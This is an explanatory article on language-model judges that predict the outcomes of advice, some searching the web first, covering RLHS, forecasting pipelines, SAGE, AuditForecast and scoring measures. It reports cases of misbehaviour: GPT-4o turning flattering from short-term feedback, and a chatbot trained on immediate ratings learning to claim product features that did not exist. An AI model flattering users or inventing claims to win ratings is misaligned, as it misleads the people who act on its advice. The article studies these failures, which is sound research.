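# Language-model judges that search for evidence before predicting what an action will lead to

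## What an outcome judge does and why it might search

An outcome judge is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that rates advice, or an action someone is about to take, by predicting what would follow from it. The advice usually comes from another language model, the proposing model, which many papers call the policy. Developers can use the judge's ratings to train the proposing model, to choose among several suggestions, or to stop a bad one before anyone acts on it. An unaided judge predicts from its prompt and what it learned in training, but a searching judge first looks for evidence in a collection of documents or on the web.

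A tenant whose boiler has not worked for a month asks a chatbot what to do, and it tells her to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs it. The reply is firm and sympathetic, and she may well give it five stars. Whether the advice is good depends on what the landlord does next and what local law allows him to do.

### Ratings that come too early

Chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's replies and training pushes the model towards the replies they liked. People normally rate a reply before its consequences occur. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the model had become flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and named thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals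 it trains on.

Experiments have produced similar evidence. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. The flattered group was then about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across this and two related experiments, participants rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering model more. They only stated what they intended to do, so the experiments don't show what happened to the relationships afterwards.

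Raters who are asked to think further ahead are still guessing about the future. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) studies *persona collapse*, the tendency of advice models to fall into one voice. Its raters ranked replies by which one the person would most want now and by which would help more in the longer term. The second ranking required them to predict outcomes, as an outcome judge does, with no more access to those outcomes than a model has.

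### RLHS: rate the advice after a simulated future

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed having the evaluator rate a conversation later, after seeing a simulated outcome. The proposing model first talks to a user, who acts on its advice. A world model, which predicts how a situation develops, then generates the outcome.

The argument for this is about incentives more than foresight. An evaluator who rates on the spot has to forecast how things will go, and the forecast rests on beliefs that the chatbot has just been shaping. A chatbot that makes a customer too optimistic collects credit for the optimism. If the forecast comes from a world model that never sees the conversation, overselling no longer pays, and this holds even when the world model is mediocre. (An outcome judge that reads the sales pitch along with the proposed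 action gives some of this protection away.)

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of a chatbot giving advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping simulation, a customer chooses among three options and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see a table of each option's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask it for this information. The "true utility" of the visit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying \$1,860 when a \$1,438 set met the requirement scores 0.77.

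In the simulated shop, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as both evaluator and world model. Training the small Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but lowered true utility to −0.71, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products did not have. Training it instead on ratings given after the simulated outcome resulted in lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher true utility, 0.18. When the small model served as its own world model, true utility still reached 0.12.

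The human experiment used two versions of Llama-3-8B, one from each kind of training, with 200 participants across ten shopping scenarios. Participants questioned the chatbot, bought something or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate was calculated from those choices.

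| Human shopping study | Trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight ratings (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The worse adviser did slightly better in the first row, so anyone who looked only at that row would have picked it. For the RLHF model, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

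I would not rely on the study's very small p-values (around 10⁻⁸ for utility), because ten scenarios with pre-written replies are a small sample of what each model would say, but the direction of the effect looks solid. My bigger reservation is that participants saw a true fact taken from a table the experimenters had written, so nobody in the human study had to predict anything. That is a fair test of the training method, but it doesn't show whether a model can predict outcomes where no such table exists.

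Outside the laboratory, there is usually no single answer known to be right. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) point out that several products may suit the same person, and that the recommendation on record may be poor advice. They showed each of six models its own car recommendation beside one from an online community. Where the two differed, the models preferred the community's choice in only 1.9 to 6.5% of eligible cases. Neither the recorded answer nor the model's preference shows which car would have served the buyer better.

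Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture the causes at work in situations with many stages, and that people value the same outcome differently. They also report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A \$770 machine had them, but the RLHS chatbot mentioned only a \$950 machine, which also had them, and the customer bought it. The evaluator could not see the options the customer didn't choose, so the simulated hindsight gave the chatbot little reason to mention them. A judge has the same limitation if it predicts only what follows from the advice and not what would have followed from the alternative.

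### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

An outcome judge has two jobs, and a simplified version of the formalism in *RLHS* keeps them apart:

$$V(a) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid s, a)\; U(\tau; \theta)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ the situation, $\tau$ a possible course of events, and $\theta$ what the person cares about. $P$ is the prediction of how likely each course of events is if the person takes the action, and $U$ is the valuation of how good that course of events would be for this person.

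Suppose the judge predicts that if the tenant withholds rent, there is a 0.7 chance that the landlord repairs the boiler (worth +1) and a 0.3 chance that he starts eviction proceedings (worth −2). Withholding rent scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so it is worth doing. The judge then finds that the local rules favour landlords, and it lowers the chance of a repair to 0.6 and raises the chance of eviction to 0.4. The score drops to −0.2, so withholding rent is no longer worth doing. Even without this new information, the score would be −0.2 for a tenant with a small child who rates eviction at −3.

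Searching mainly affects $P$. A judge can look up tenancy law on the web, but not how much this woman would mind moving. Searching can also inform a valuation, for example by turning up professional guidance on what counts as serious harm, but it will not usually reveal that a judge values the wrong thing.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) illustrates the risk of not keeping these jobs separate. It trains a model on simulated user engagement, which the paper calls a useful proxy and "not an oracle". But engagement is an immediate reaction, so even a perfect forecast of it, used as the reward, could bring back the trouble OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

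### Why an unaided judge gets outcomes wrong

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that operate computers, traces bad predictions to three causes, all of which also apply to the tenant's case.

- Training stops at some date, and the world goes on. If her city changed its rules on withheld rent last spring, an unaided judge may predict confidently from the old ones.
- A model may know a subject in general and not the setting at hand. It can have read a great deal about renting and very little about this city's housing tribunal, so its prediction describes how such disputes go on average, or how they go wherever most of its text came from.
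- Models invent detail, which the field calls hallucination. A judge may predict that the tenant will win under a provision that does not exist, in the same fluent prose it would use for a real one.

Errors also accumulate along a rollout, a predicted sequence of states that would follow from an action. In a three-step rollout, the tenant might stop paying, the landlord might serve notice, and a tribunal might hear the case. If each step independently had a 90% chance of being right, all three would be right 73% of the time. With ten steps, that falls to 35%.

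Retrieval is the obvious remedy to try. It means finding relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt before it answers, for example the 5 best matches from 10,000 pages of housing guidance. These passages can supply a current rule or a local procedure. They can also help the judge catch an invented detail, if it checks the detail against them.

Search cannot fill the fourth gap, which is the facts of the person's own life. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can infer a user's hidden circumstances and give advice that the user could safely follow. A language-model judge scores the advice's potential for harm against a written description of those circumstances. The judge agrees closely with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance). But without such a description, a judge of the advice given to the tenant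 might lack the fact that her landlord is also her employer, and no housing website would mention it.

### Scoring a prediction

There are several ways to score a forecast once the outcome is known, and they can give conflicting results. The simplest is accuracy, the share of verdicts that turn out right. It doesn't measure how sure the judge was.

The Brier score does. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality risk in Toronto, Canada*, a medical study that uses the same measures, gives it as

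$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens costs 0.04; the same forecast for an event that does not happen costs 0.64.

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a judge gives each of 100 plans a 0.8 chance of success, about 80 should succeed. If only 60 do, the judge is overconfident. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank events that happen above events that do not. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of risk prediction in surgery, explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. An AUC of 0.75 means that the forecasts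 rank three out of four such pairs correctly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose 30 plans in 100 succeed. A judge that gives every plan a 0.3 chance has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21, but its AUC is 0.5 and it is useless for choosing between plans. Another judge gives 0.51 to every plan that will succeed and 0.49 to every plan that will fail. It has 100% accuracy and an AUC of 1, but a worse Brier score of 0.24. For this reason, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical prediction, recommends reporting at least calibration and discrimination. None of these scores measures how well a judge values the outcomes it predicts. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* makes a similar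 point in medical statistics.

### Where the evidence comes from

All of these measures need a known outcome, which everyday advice rarely has. In one of the few trials that followed people up, the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about health, careers or relationships (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Even these results could not be used to score an outcome judge's predictions, because a change in general well-being does not show whether a particular suggestion was sound, or how the person would have fared by ignoring it.

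So most of the numbers on searching judges come from four other kinds of task. Computer tasks are the closest in form to judging advice because they have a definite action (such as a click), a next state that shows whether the prediction was right, and often a tutorial to look up. But software is far more predictable than a person such as a landlord. Research experiments also pair an action with a result, which the judge has to predict before anyone runs the experiment. Even specialists may be unsure of the result, but it is a measurement, and the judge hardly has to consider what it is worth to a particular person.

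Event forecasting systems search the news before giving a probability for public events such as elections. Forecasting these events is the best test of calibration under real uncertainty. But the question is usually what *will* happen, not what would happen if someone took a certain step, and elections get extensive news coverage while a private problem like the tenant's boiler gets none. Judging factual answers is the furthest from prediction, since the judge only checks whether a claim is true now. It still matters for advice, because the tenant's decision depends on a factual claim about withheld rent, and a judge that misreads the page stating the rule will base its prediction on a mistaken premise.

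## From a proposed action to a scored outcome

A searching judge turns a piece of advice into a question about the future, looks for evidence, and converts the answer into a score. The full procedure has eight steps: state the outcome, write queries, retrieve pages, filter and rank them, summarise them, predict, value the outcome, and record which source supports which step. Most of the systems described here forecast public events or check factual answers, so they stop at a probability or a verdict without valuing the outcome.

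An invented example shows the steps at work. A man with one suitcase wants to fly to his sister's city on Friday 18 December. An assistant advises him to book two flights on separate tickets, with 75 minutes between them at a hub airport. This saves \$120 compared with a single ticket for the whole journey, but if he misses the second flight, a new seat and a hotel room will cost him \$600. If $p$ is the chance that he misses it, the advice is worth

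$$V = 120 - 600p$$

The formula assigns no risk to the single ticket, assuming the airline would rebook him at its own expense. The advice breaks even at a risk of 20%. A judge that doesn't search considers 75 minutes a comfortable connection, estimates the risk at 10% and scores the advice at +60. A judge that looks up connection times and ticket rules estimates the risk at 30% and scores the same advice at −60.

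### A question with a date and a test

The second airline's boarding record can show whether the traveler, having booked these flights and boarded the first on 18 December, also boarded the second. That makes this a better question to ask than "Is this a good itinerary?", which has no answer that anyone could check. The question includes the condition that he boards the first flight because otherwise, if he stayed home with flu, that would count as a missed connection.

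*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this step for public events. One language-model agent drafts rough questions from a news article or company report, and a second adds exact criteria for settling them. Further agents rate each question on its quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent could settle it later. Keeping only top-rated questions and removing duplicates cut 14,073 drafts to 1,499. An expert checked 100 of these by hand and found three with no valid answer. For two of them, the permitted sources did not publish the necessary data.

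The agents search the web even while drafting questions. In earlier trials without search, models wrote plausible questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when its launch had already moved to 2026. A judge of travel advice could similarly assume that a flight still runs on Fridays when it no longer does.

A judge can also split the question into parts. When Bosse and colleagues did this for event forecasts, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. For the man's connection, the parts are how late the first flight usually lands, how long he needs to get from the gate to the second airline's bag drop, and when the bag drop closes. There may well be a web page on each part, even though none covers his journey. Splitting the question requires more searching and adds a chance of error when the judge combines the answers.

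### Queries and the pages they should find

The cheapest option is to paste the question into a search engine. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, a benchmark built on prediction-market questions, use a plan of up to four queries instead. One looks for the rule and source that will settle the question, one for current news, one for how often similar events happen, and one for reasons why the likely outcome may fail. If the results leave a gap, a language model writes up to two more. For the flights, the plan could look like this:

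| Purpose | Query | Page sought |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | second airline, bag drop closing time, missed flight, separate booking | The airline's ticket conditions |
| Current news | hub airport, passport queues, December 2026 | Airport notices and local news |
| Base rate | first flight, Friday arrivals, minutes late | Punctuality statistics |
| Counterevidence | hub airport, minimum connection time, separate tickets | The airport's page on connections |
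| Follow-up | hub airport, time from gate to baggage reclaim and bag drop | The airport's transfer guide |

The counterevidence query is the easiest to leave out and probably the most useful here. An unaided judge predicts that the man will make his connection, so it is unlikely to search for pages about people who missed theirs.

### Retrieving, filtering and summarising

A judge can search the open web or a fixed collection. Fixed collections suit subjects with a settled literature. For example, *R-WoM* retrieves and reranks tutorials for computer tasks, and Wen and colleagues use an agent that retrieves papers to predict the results of research experiments. A fixed collection gives the same results each time, and someone can vet it beforehand, but only the web is likely to have current information, such as the state of passport queues this December.

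The choice of web search service matters a good deal. Tao and colleagues gave four commercial services the same initial queries and got largely different pages from each. In their event forecasts, switching service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models they tested. Querying two services costs more but makes the judge less dependent on either one's rankings.

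*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes how a typical event-forecasting pipeline handles the next steps. A language model writes five queries, and the system adds the original question as a sixth. It retrieves the 20 closest articles by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The language model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. One version keeps up to ten articles rated 4 or higher, while a stricter version keeps up to five rated 5 or higher. The model condenses the remaining articles into bullet points and makes five separate forecasts, and the system takes their median.

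A strict filter keeps the prompt short, but it may discard a dull page of ticket conditions and keep a lively blog post about the same airport. The rating also measures only relevance, so an unreliable page can score 6.

Summaries carry a similar risk because they can omit conditions. Suppose the airport's page gives a minimum connection time of 60 minutes for passengers on a single ticket, whose bags the airline moves for them. If the summary shortens this to "minimum connection time: 60 minutes", the judge will conclude that a 75-minute connection is plenty. Including the exact sentence with the summary makes the prompt longer but keeps the single-ticket condition, which decides this case.

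### SAGE: search, reflect and search again

A pipeline that searches only once cannot act on what it learns from the first results. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, built a judge that can. It checks whether a short answer to a factual question is correct, so it doesn't predict anything, but their experiments separate the contributions of the different steps unusually well. One language model does all the work apart from the search itself:

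1. It writes a query from the question alone, without looking at the answer it has to judge.
2. A search engine returns up to three snippets, each with a title, some text and a web address.
3. The model summarises the snippets.
4. It compares the summary with the answer and notes whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and what is missing.
5. It writes a new query aimed at the gap and returns to step 2.

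After three rounds, the model reads all its queries, summaries and reflections, then gives a verdict of true or false with a reason. In the flight example, the model might find the 60-minute minimum in the first round. It would then note in its reflection that this figure applies to single tickets, and next search for how long it takes to collect a suitcase and check it in again.

Three graduate researchers graded the same answers using reference answers. The table shows each judge's agreement with the researchers' majority verdict, again as Cohen's kappa. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers and was the judge in every row except the three-model vote, where it was one of the three. AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions, and HotpotQA consists of questions that need facts from more than one source.

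| Judge of factual answers | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| No search, majority of three models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, straight to a verdict | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| One round with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search raised agreement more than ten votes without search did. This would be expected if the judge mainly lacks facts, since polling a model repeatedly can't supply a fact it never learned. Without search, judges tended to accept whatever answer they were given, which would be a serious fault in a judge of advice.

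The kappa of 0.91 probably overstates how well the method works. When the same judge assessed answers from two other models on AmbigQA, its kappa was 0.80 and 0.75. On the set where the searching judge reached 0.91, GPT-4 reached only 0.70 even though it had the reference answers. It would be odd if web search were better than an answer key. The judges in the main experiments are also all old models now, so a current model might start well above 0.38 and have less to gain.

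Badshah and colleagues also removed or replaced individual parts of their judge. When they used the original question as the search query, macro-F1 (a score out of 1 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers) fell from 0.96 to 0.84 on AmbigQA and from 0.85 to 0.82 on HotpotQA. Replacing the search engine Serper with Tavily lowered kappa after three rounds on AmbigQA from 0.91 to 0.70. A fourth round made the results worse because redundant and irrelevant material filled the prompt. Three rounds took about 26 seconds and cost less than half a cent per answer, while a judge without search took under 2 seconds.

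Better searching would not fix every mistake. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the judge disagreed with the human majority. In 32 cases the judge had accurate evidence but reasoned badly from it, in 23 it misunderstood the question, and in 15 it lacked enough evidence.

*FutureSim* (2026) provides some support for repeated searching in event forecasting too. GPT-5.5 did better when it could keep searching than when it made one query the day before each question resolved. With the single query, its Brier skill score was strongly negative, meaning its forecasts were worse than the reference forecast.

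### Build a model first, or search first

In SAGE, gaps in the evidence determine the next query. Another approach is to decide beforehand how to calculate the answer and search only for the inputs. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for public events with a system called AuditForecast. After a light search for context, the agent chooses a quantitative model if one fits the question, lists the inputs it needs, looks them up and computes a base probability. It then looks for circumstances that the model leaves out.

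To test whether the order mattered, Cao and colleagues compared this with a version that searched freely and then built a model from what it found. Building the model first took an average of 11.7 searches per question, compared with 23.9 for searching first. The Brier score of the base probability was 0.0802 with the model built first and 0.0882 with the search done first.

The reduction in searches is more convincing than the difference in accuracy, because the test covered only 37 events. A single forecast of 0.62 instead of 0.30 for an event that didn't happen would account for that whole difference. There is still good reason to expect a model to help, because the agent can use it to decide which numbers to look for and when it has enough.

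But some questions have no natural model. Share prices and airport connections can be modelled fairly naturally, but it is much harder to model whether a landlord will retaliate against a tenant. In such cases AuditForecast falls back on a qualitative estimate, which removes much of the reason to model first. Searching first is also safer when the judge knows too little to choose a model. An unaided judge of the flights might base its calculation on the 60-minute minimum and never discover that the minimum doesn't apply.

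After reading the ticket conditions, the searching judge can estimate the chance that the man misses his second flight. The second airline closes its bag drop 40 minutes before departure, which leaves him 35 of his 75 minutes. He needs about 25 to get through passport control, collect his suitcase and reach the desk, so he will miss the flight if he lands more than 10 minutes late. The first flight is that late on 25% of Fridays, so the base probability is 0.25.

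### From evidence to a probability

The judge still has to allow for the Christmas rush. It could read everything and settle on a number that feels right, which is how many forecasting agents work. AuditForecast makes the adjustment in odds instead. For a base probability $p_0$, the odds are $o_0 = p_0/(1-p_0)$, and each further circumstance gets a multiplier $LR_i$:

$$o = o_0 \times LR_1 \times \dots \times LR_n, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

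Each multiplier estimates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event were going to happen, divided by its probability otherwise. A multiplier above 1 raises the probability of the event, and one below 1 lowers it. For the flights, the base odds are 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. If the judge assigns a multiplier of 1.3 to an airport notice about long holiday queues, the odds become 0.43 and the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

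Multiplying in this way is valid only if the circumstances are independent given the outcome, so AuditForecast first checks whether the base probability already includes the circumstance. The 25% came from Friday arrivals, so the judge must not raise the risk because the flight often runs late on Fridays. AuditForecast also checks whether two circumstances share a cause. "School holidays" and "long passport queues" are largely the same thing at this airport. If the judge gave each a multiplier of 1.3, the risk would rise to 0.36 and the score would fall to −96.

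In the same small test on 37 events, the complete method had a Brier score of 0.0764. The score was 0.0817 without the first check, 0.0824 without the second, and 0.0815 when the agent weighed the circumstances in prose instead of multiplying. The complete method did better than all three variants, but the differences are even smaller than the one between modelling first and searching first.

The paper's worked example is a forecast of whether Apple's shares would close above \$300 on 19 May 2026. Three research agents made between 21 and 33 searches and gave probabilities from 0.43 to 0.75. AuditForecast made 12 searches and computed a base probability of 0.236 from the latest share price and its volatility. It then applied multipliers of 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 for the share's repeated failure to stay above \$300, and 1.12 for good company results. This gave a final probability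 of 0.19, and the shares did not close above \$300. One success proves little, but a reader who thinks 0.78 is too low can change it and recalculate.

One model can gather the evidence and another can make the prediction. Bosse and colleagues had an agent do the research, then gave its findings to a forecasting model in a single call. This let several models forecast from the same evidence, including one released after the research was finished. The drawback is that the forecasting model, unlike SAGE's judge, can't request a missing page.

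A single forecast is noisy under any of these arrangements. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, a small 7-billion-parameter model forecast the same public events twice with different random seeds. Its probabilities moved by 0.06 on average, even though each was the median of five forecasts, and 12% of its forecasts flipped. A shift of that size wouldn't change the verdict on a connection with a 30% risk, but it could reverse the verdict on one at 22%. Calibrated thresholds for withholding a verdict are meant for such close cases.

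### Valuing the outcome and comparing the options

The judge can find part of the value by searching. It can look up the price of a new seat and a hotel room, and confirm that the second airline doesn't have to rebook a passenger who arrives late on another airline's flight. The rest depends on how much the trip matters to the man. If it is for his sister's wedding and missing it would be as bad for him as losing \$2,000, even a 10% risk gives a score of −80.

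The judge often has several itineraries to consider, and it can score each separately or compare them directly. Evidence on this choice comes from judges that rated the quality of chatbot replies rather than predicting outcomes. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 values, so 67% of pairs tied. Choosing the highest-scoring reply achieved 21% of the improvement over random selection that always choosing the best reply would have achieved.

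Landesberg then asked the judge which reply was better in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which makes both percentages look better than they would on hard choices. In a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each candidate separately.

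Direct comparison also makes a judge easier to distract. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the reply that a judge had rejected and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared two replies, but only 9% when it scored them separately. When the replies were of equal quality, separate scores tied in 85 to 93% of cases, depending on the model, while direct comparisons tied in only 2 to 7%. These ties look like correct answers because the replies were equally good, unlike Landesberg's ties, which look like lost information because the candidates really differed.

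A third method is to rank all the candidates in one list, as *R-WoM* does with rollouts. *EvoRS* (2026), which surveys ways of scoring replies, notes that this can distinguish more clearly between answers to the same prompt. It adds that comparing pairs is sensitive to the order in which they are presented and takes more computation than scoring each answer separately. Scoring four candidates separately takes four judgments, while comparing every pair takes six, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

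The main argument for having an outcome judge give absolute scores is that a ranking cannot reject every option. If the assistant offers only a 75-minute and a 60-minute connection, the 75-minute one will rank first even though it is worth −60. Scores in dollars are also less likely to tie than marks out of 100.

It is probably best to give each itinerary an absolute score based on the same evidence and then compare the scores. Suppose a later second flight gives the man four hours at the hub, saves \$90 and carries a 5% risk. It scores 90 − 30 = +60, higher than both the single ticket, at 0, and the assistant's suggestion. If the delay statistics are somewhat wrong, both scores for separate tickets will change, but their order will probably stay the same.

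### Recording which source supports which step

The simplest record is a paragraph of reasoning with links at the end, which doesn't show what each link contributed. AuditForecast's report has a fixed form. It states the method, inputs and assumptions behind the base probability. For each later adjustment it gives the evidence, the reason it was not already in the base probability, and the multiplier. A record of the judge's reasoning about the flights could look like this:

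| Step | Recorded reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Bag drop closes 40 minutes before departure, so 75 − 40 = 35 minutes | Second airline's ticket conditions |
| Time needed | About 25 minutes from gate to bag drop, with a suitcase; the 60-minute minimum covers single tickets only | Airport's transfer guide and connections page |
| Base probability | Late by more than 10 minutes on 25% of Fridays: 0.25 | Punctuality statistics |
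| Adjustment | Holiday queues, multiplier 1.3: 0.30 | Airport notice; the multiplier is the judge's estimate |
| Cost of missing the flight | No right to rebooking; new seat and hotel, \$600 | Ticket conditions, current fares and hotel prices |
| Score | 120 − 600 × 0.30 = −60 | Arithmetic |

Someone who doubts the verdict can now see which entries to challenge. If the man has only hand luggage and has already checked in online, the first two rows no longer apply and the risk may be far lower. The 1.3 is the weakest entry because the notice supports the direction of the adjustment but not its size.

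A record like this also lets developers find out later which steps went wrong. Cao and colleagues had a language model compare AuditForecast's adjustments with what then happened to share prices. The model judged 73% of the adjustments right in direction and 66% about right in size, and those it judged wrong in size were much more often too large than too small. A developer could respond by moving the multipliers closer to 1, a correction that would be hard to identify from the final probabilities alone.

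## When to search and when to give no verdict

Searching before every verdict is the simplest policy, and it may be good enough for a judge that handles a few cases a day. But training a proposing model on the judge's ratings can take a million verdicts. At the price and speed of SAGE's three rounds, searching before each one would cost up to \$5,000 and take 300 days if the verdicts were run one at a time. Searching can also make a correct verdict wrong.

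A judge needs one rule for when to search and another for when to abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case on. Its coverage is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict.

### Searches that do harm

*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) measured how often retrieval helps and how often it does damage. Two Qwen3 models answered about 2,000 trivia questions, first with no passages and then with five. The passages came either from a small pool for each question, which usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The task was question answering, but a judge faces the same choice of whether to search.

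| Trivia questions | Correct without retrieval | Correct with five passages | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, small pools | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 32-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

The larger model did better without passages than with them. It already had more knowledge, so passages could correct fewer errors and were more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

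The last two columns, which are shares of all questions, also limit how much any rule for when to search can improve accuracy. A perfect rule, which would retrieve passages only where they help, would beat the better of "always search" and "never search" by the smaller of the two shares. For the larger model that is 9.2 points, which would raise accuracy from 68.2% to 77.4%. With the small pools it is only 3.7 points, so always searching is nearly as good as a perfect rule.

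Real rules fall well short of this. Dong and colleagues had each model retrieve passages only when its confidence in its unaided answer was low. With retrieval limited to an average of two passages per question, this rule beat the best policy that ignored confidence by 5.1 points for the smaller model on Wikipedia and 1.0 for the larger.

Checking how confident a model is also takes time, because the model has to answer once without searching. For the smaller model on Wikipedia, that took 107 milliseconds and answering with one passage took 132, so the rule saved time only if it skipped at least 81% of searches. SAGE's three rounds of search take about 13 times as long as a verdict without searching, so a judge like it would save time if it skipped more than one search in 13.

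Search also has mixed effects on event forecasts. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found that search helped all ten models on average but made forecasts worse in 6 of 50 combinations of model and forecasting date.

### Routing by subject

A judge can avoid useless searches by looking at what a case is about. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built the Evaluation Agent, a judge that picks the better of two chatbot replies. It has tools for checking facts on the web, running code and checking maths.

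A language model first answers a fixed set of questions about each reply. For fact-checking, these include whether the reply contains facts that a web search could check and, on a scale from 0 to 5, how likely a search is to help. If no tool seems likely to help, the system returns the verdict of a judge without tools. Otherwise, it runs the tools that seem useful. The fact-checking tool splits a reply into single claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and looks it up. A language model then compares the replies, with each claim marked true or false.

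Findeis and colleagues tested judges with and without search-based fact-checking on 100 pairs of factual replies, after planting one to three errors in one reply of each pair. A GPT-4o judge prompted only to pick the better text chose the correct reply 63% of the time without fact-checking and 81% with it. Another GPT-4o judge, with a fuller prompt that included an instruction to write its own answer before comparing, scored 78% without search and 80% with it.

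The fuller prompt thus raised the score by 15 points without any search. The two scores with search are close because Findeis and colleagues reused the same runs of the agent and changed only the ordinary judge behind it, which the agent fell back on in just 2.2% of these cases. Nearly all the difference between an 18-point gain and a 2-point gain therefore comes from the judge chosen for comparison. When a study reports a large gain over a one-line prompt, the gain may be mostly due to the poor prompt.

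Findeis and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o web search and code tools without the routing questions and the other steps did not notably improve its results on any of four test sets. With the fuller prompt, it often failed to answer in the required format.

The agent also did fairly well on general chat and safety comparisons, where its tools were of little use. It fell back on the ordinary judge 74% of the time and lost less than 2 points of agreement. Of 30 mistakes it made on these comparisons after using a tool, 9 involved the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one, when it should have picked the refusal.

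An outcome judge could search only when the outcome depends on something that other people publish, such as a law, a price or a timetable. It would then search in the cases of the tenant and the man booking flights, but not in the case of someone wondering whether to tell his brother that a joke hurt him. This rule ignores what the judge already knows, so the judge would search unnecessarily for laws it could already recite.

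### Routing by uncertainty

The researchers behind SAGE have since built a judge that searches only when it is unsure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, again have it grade short factual answers as true or false. The judge gives a verdict without searching, and the system calculates its uncertainty from $p$, the probability that the model assigns to "true":

$$U = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

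The uncertainty is highest when $p$ is 0.5 and falls towards 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. If it is no higher than a limit $t_1$, the judge keeps its verdict. Otherwise the system searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks for a new verdict. The judge keeps the new verdict if its uncertainty is no higher than a separate limit, $t_2$, and abstains otherwise.

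The limits are meant to control the false discovery rate. *SCOPE* (2026), an earlier method by the same researchers, defines this as the expected share of wrong judgments among those the judge accepts. A developer chooses a target for the rate, such as 20%, and collects answers already labelled right or wrong.

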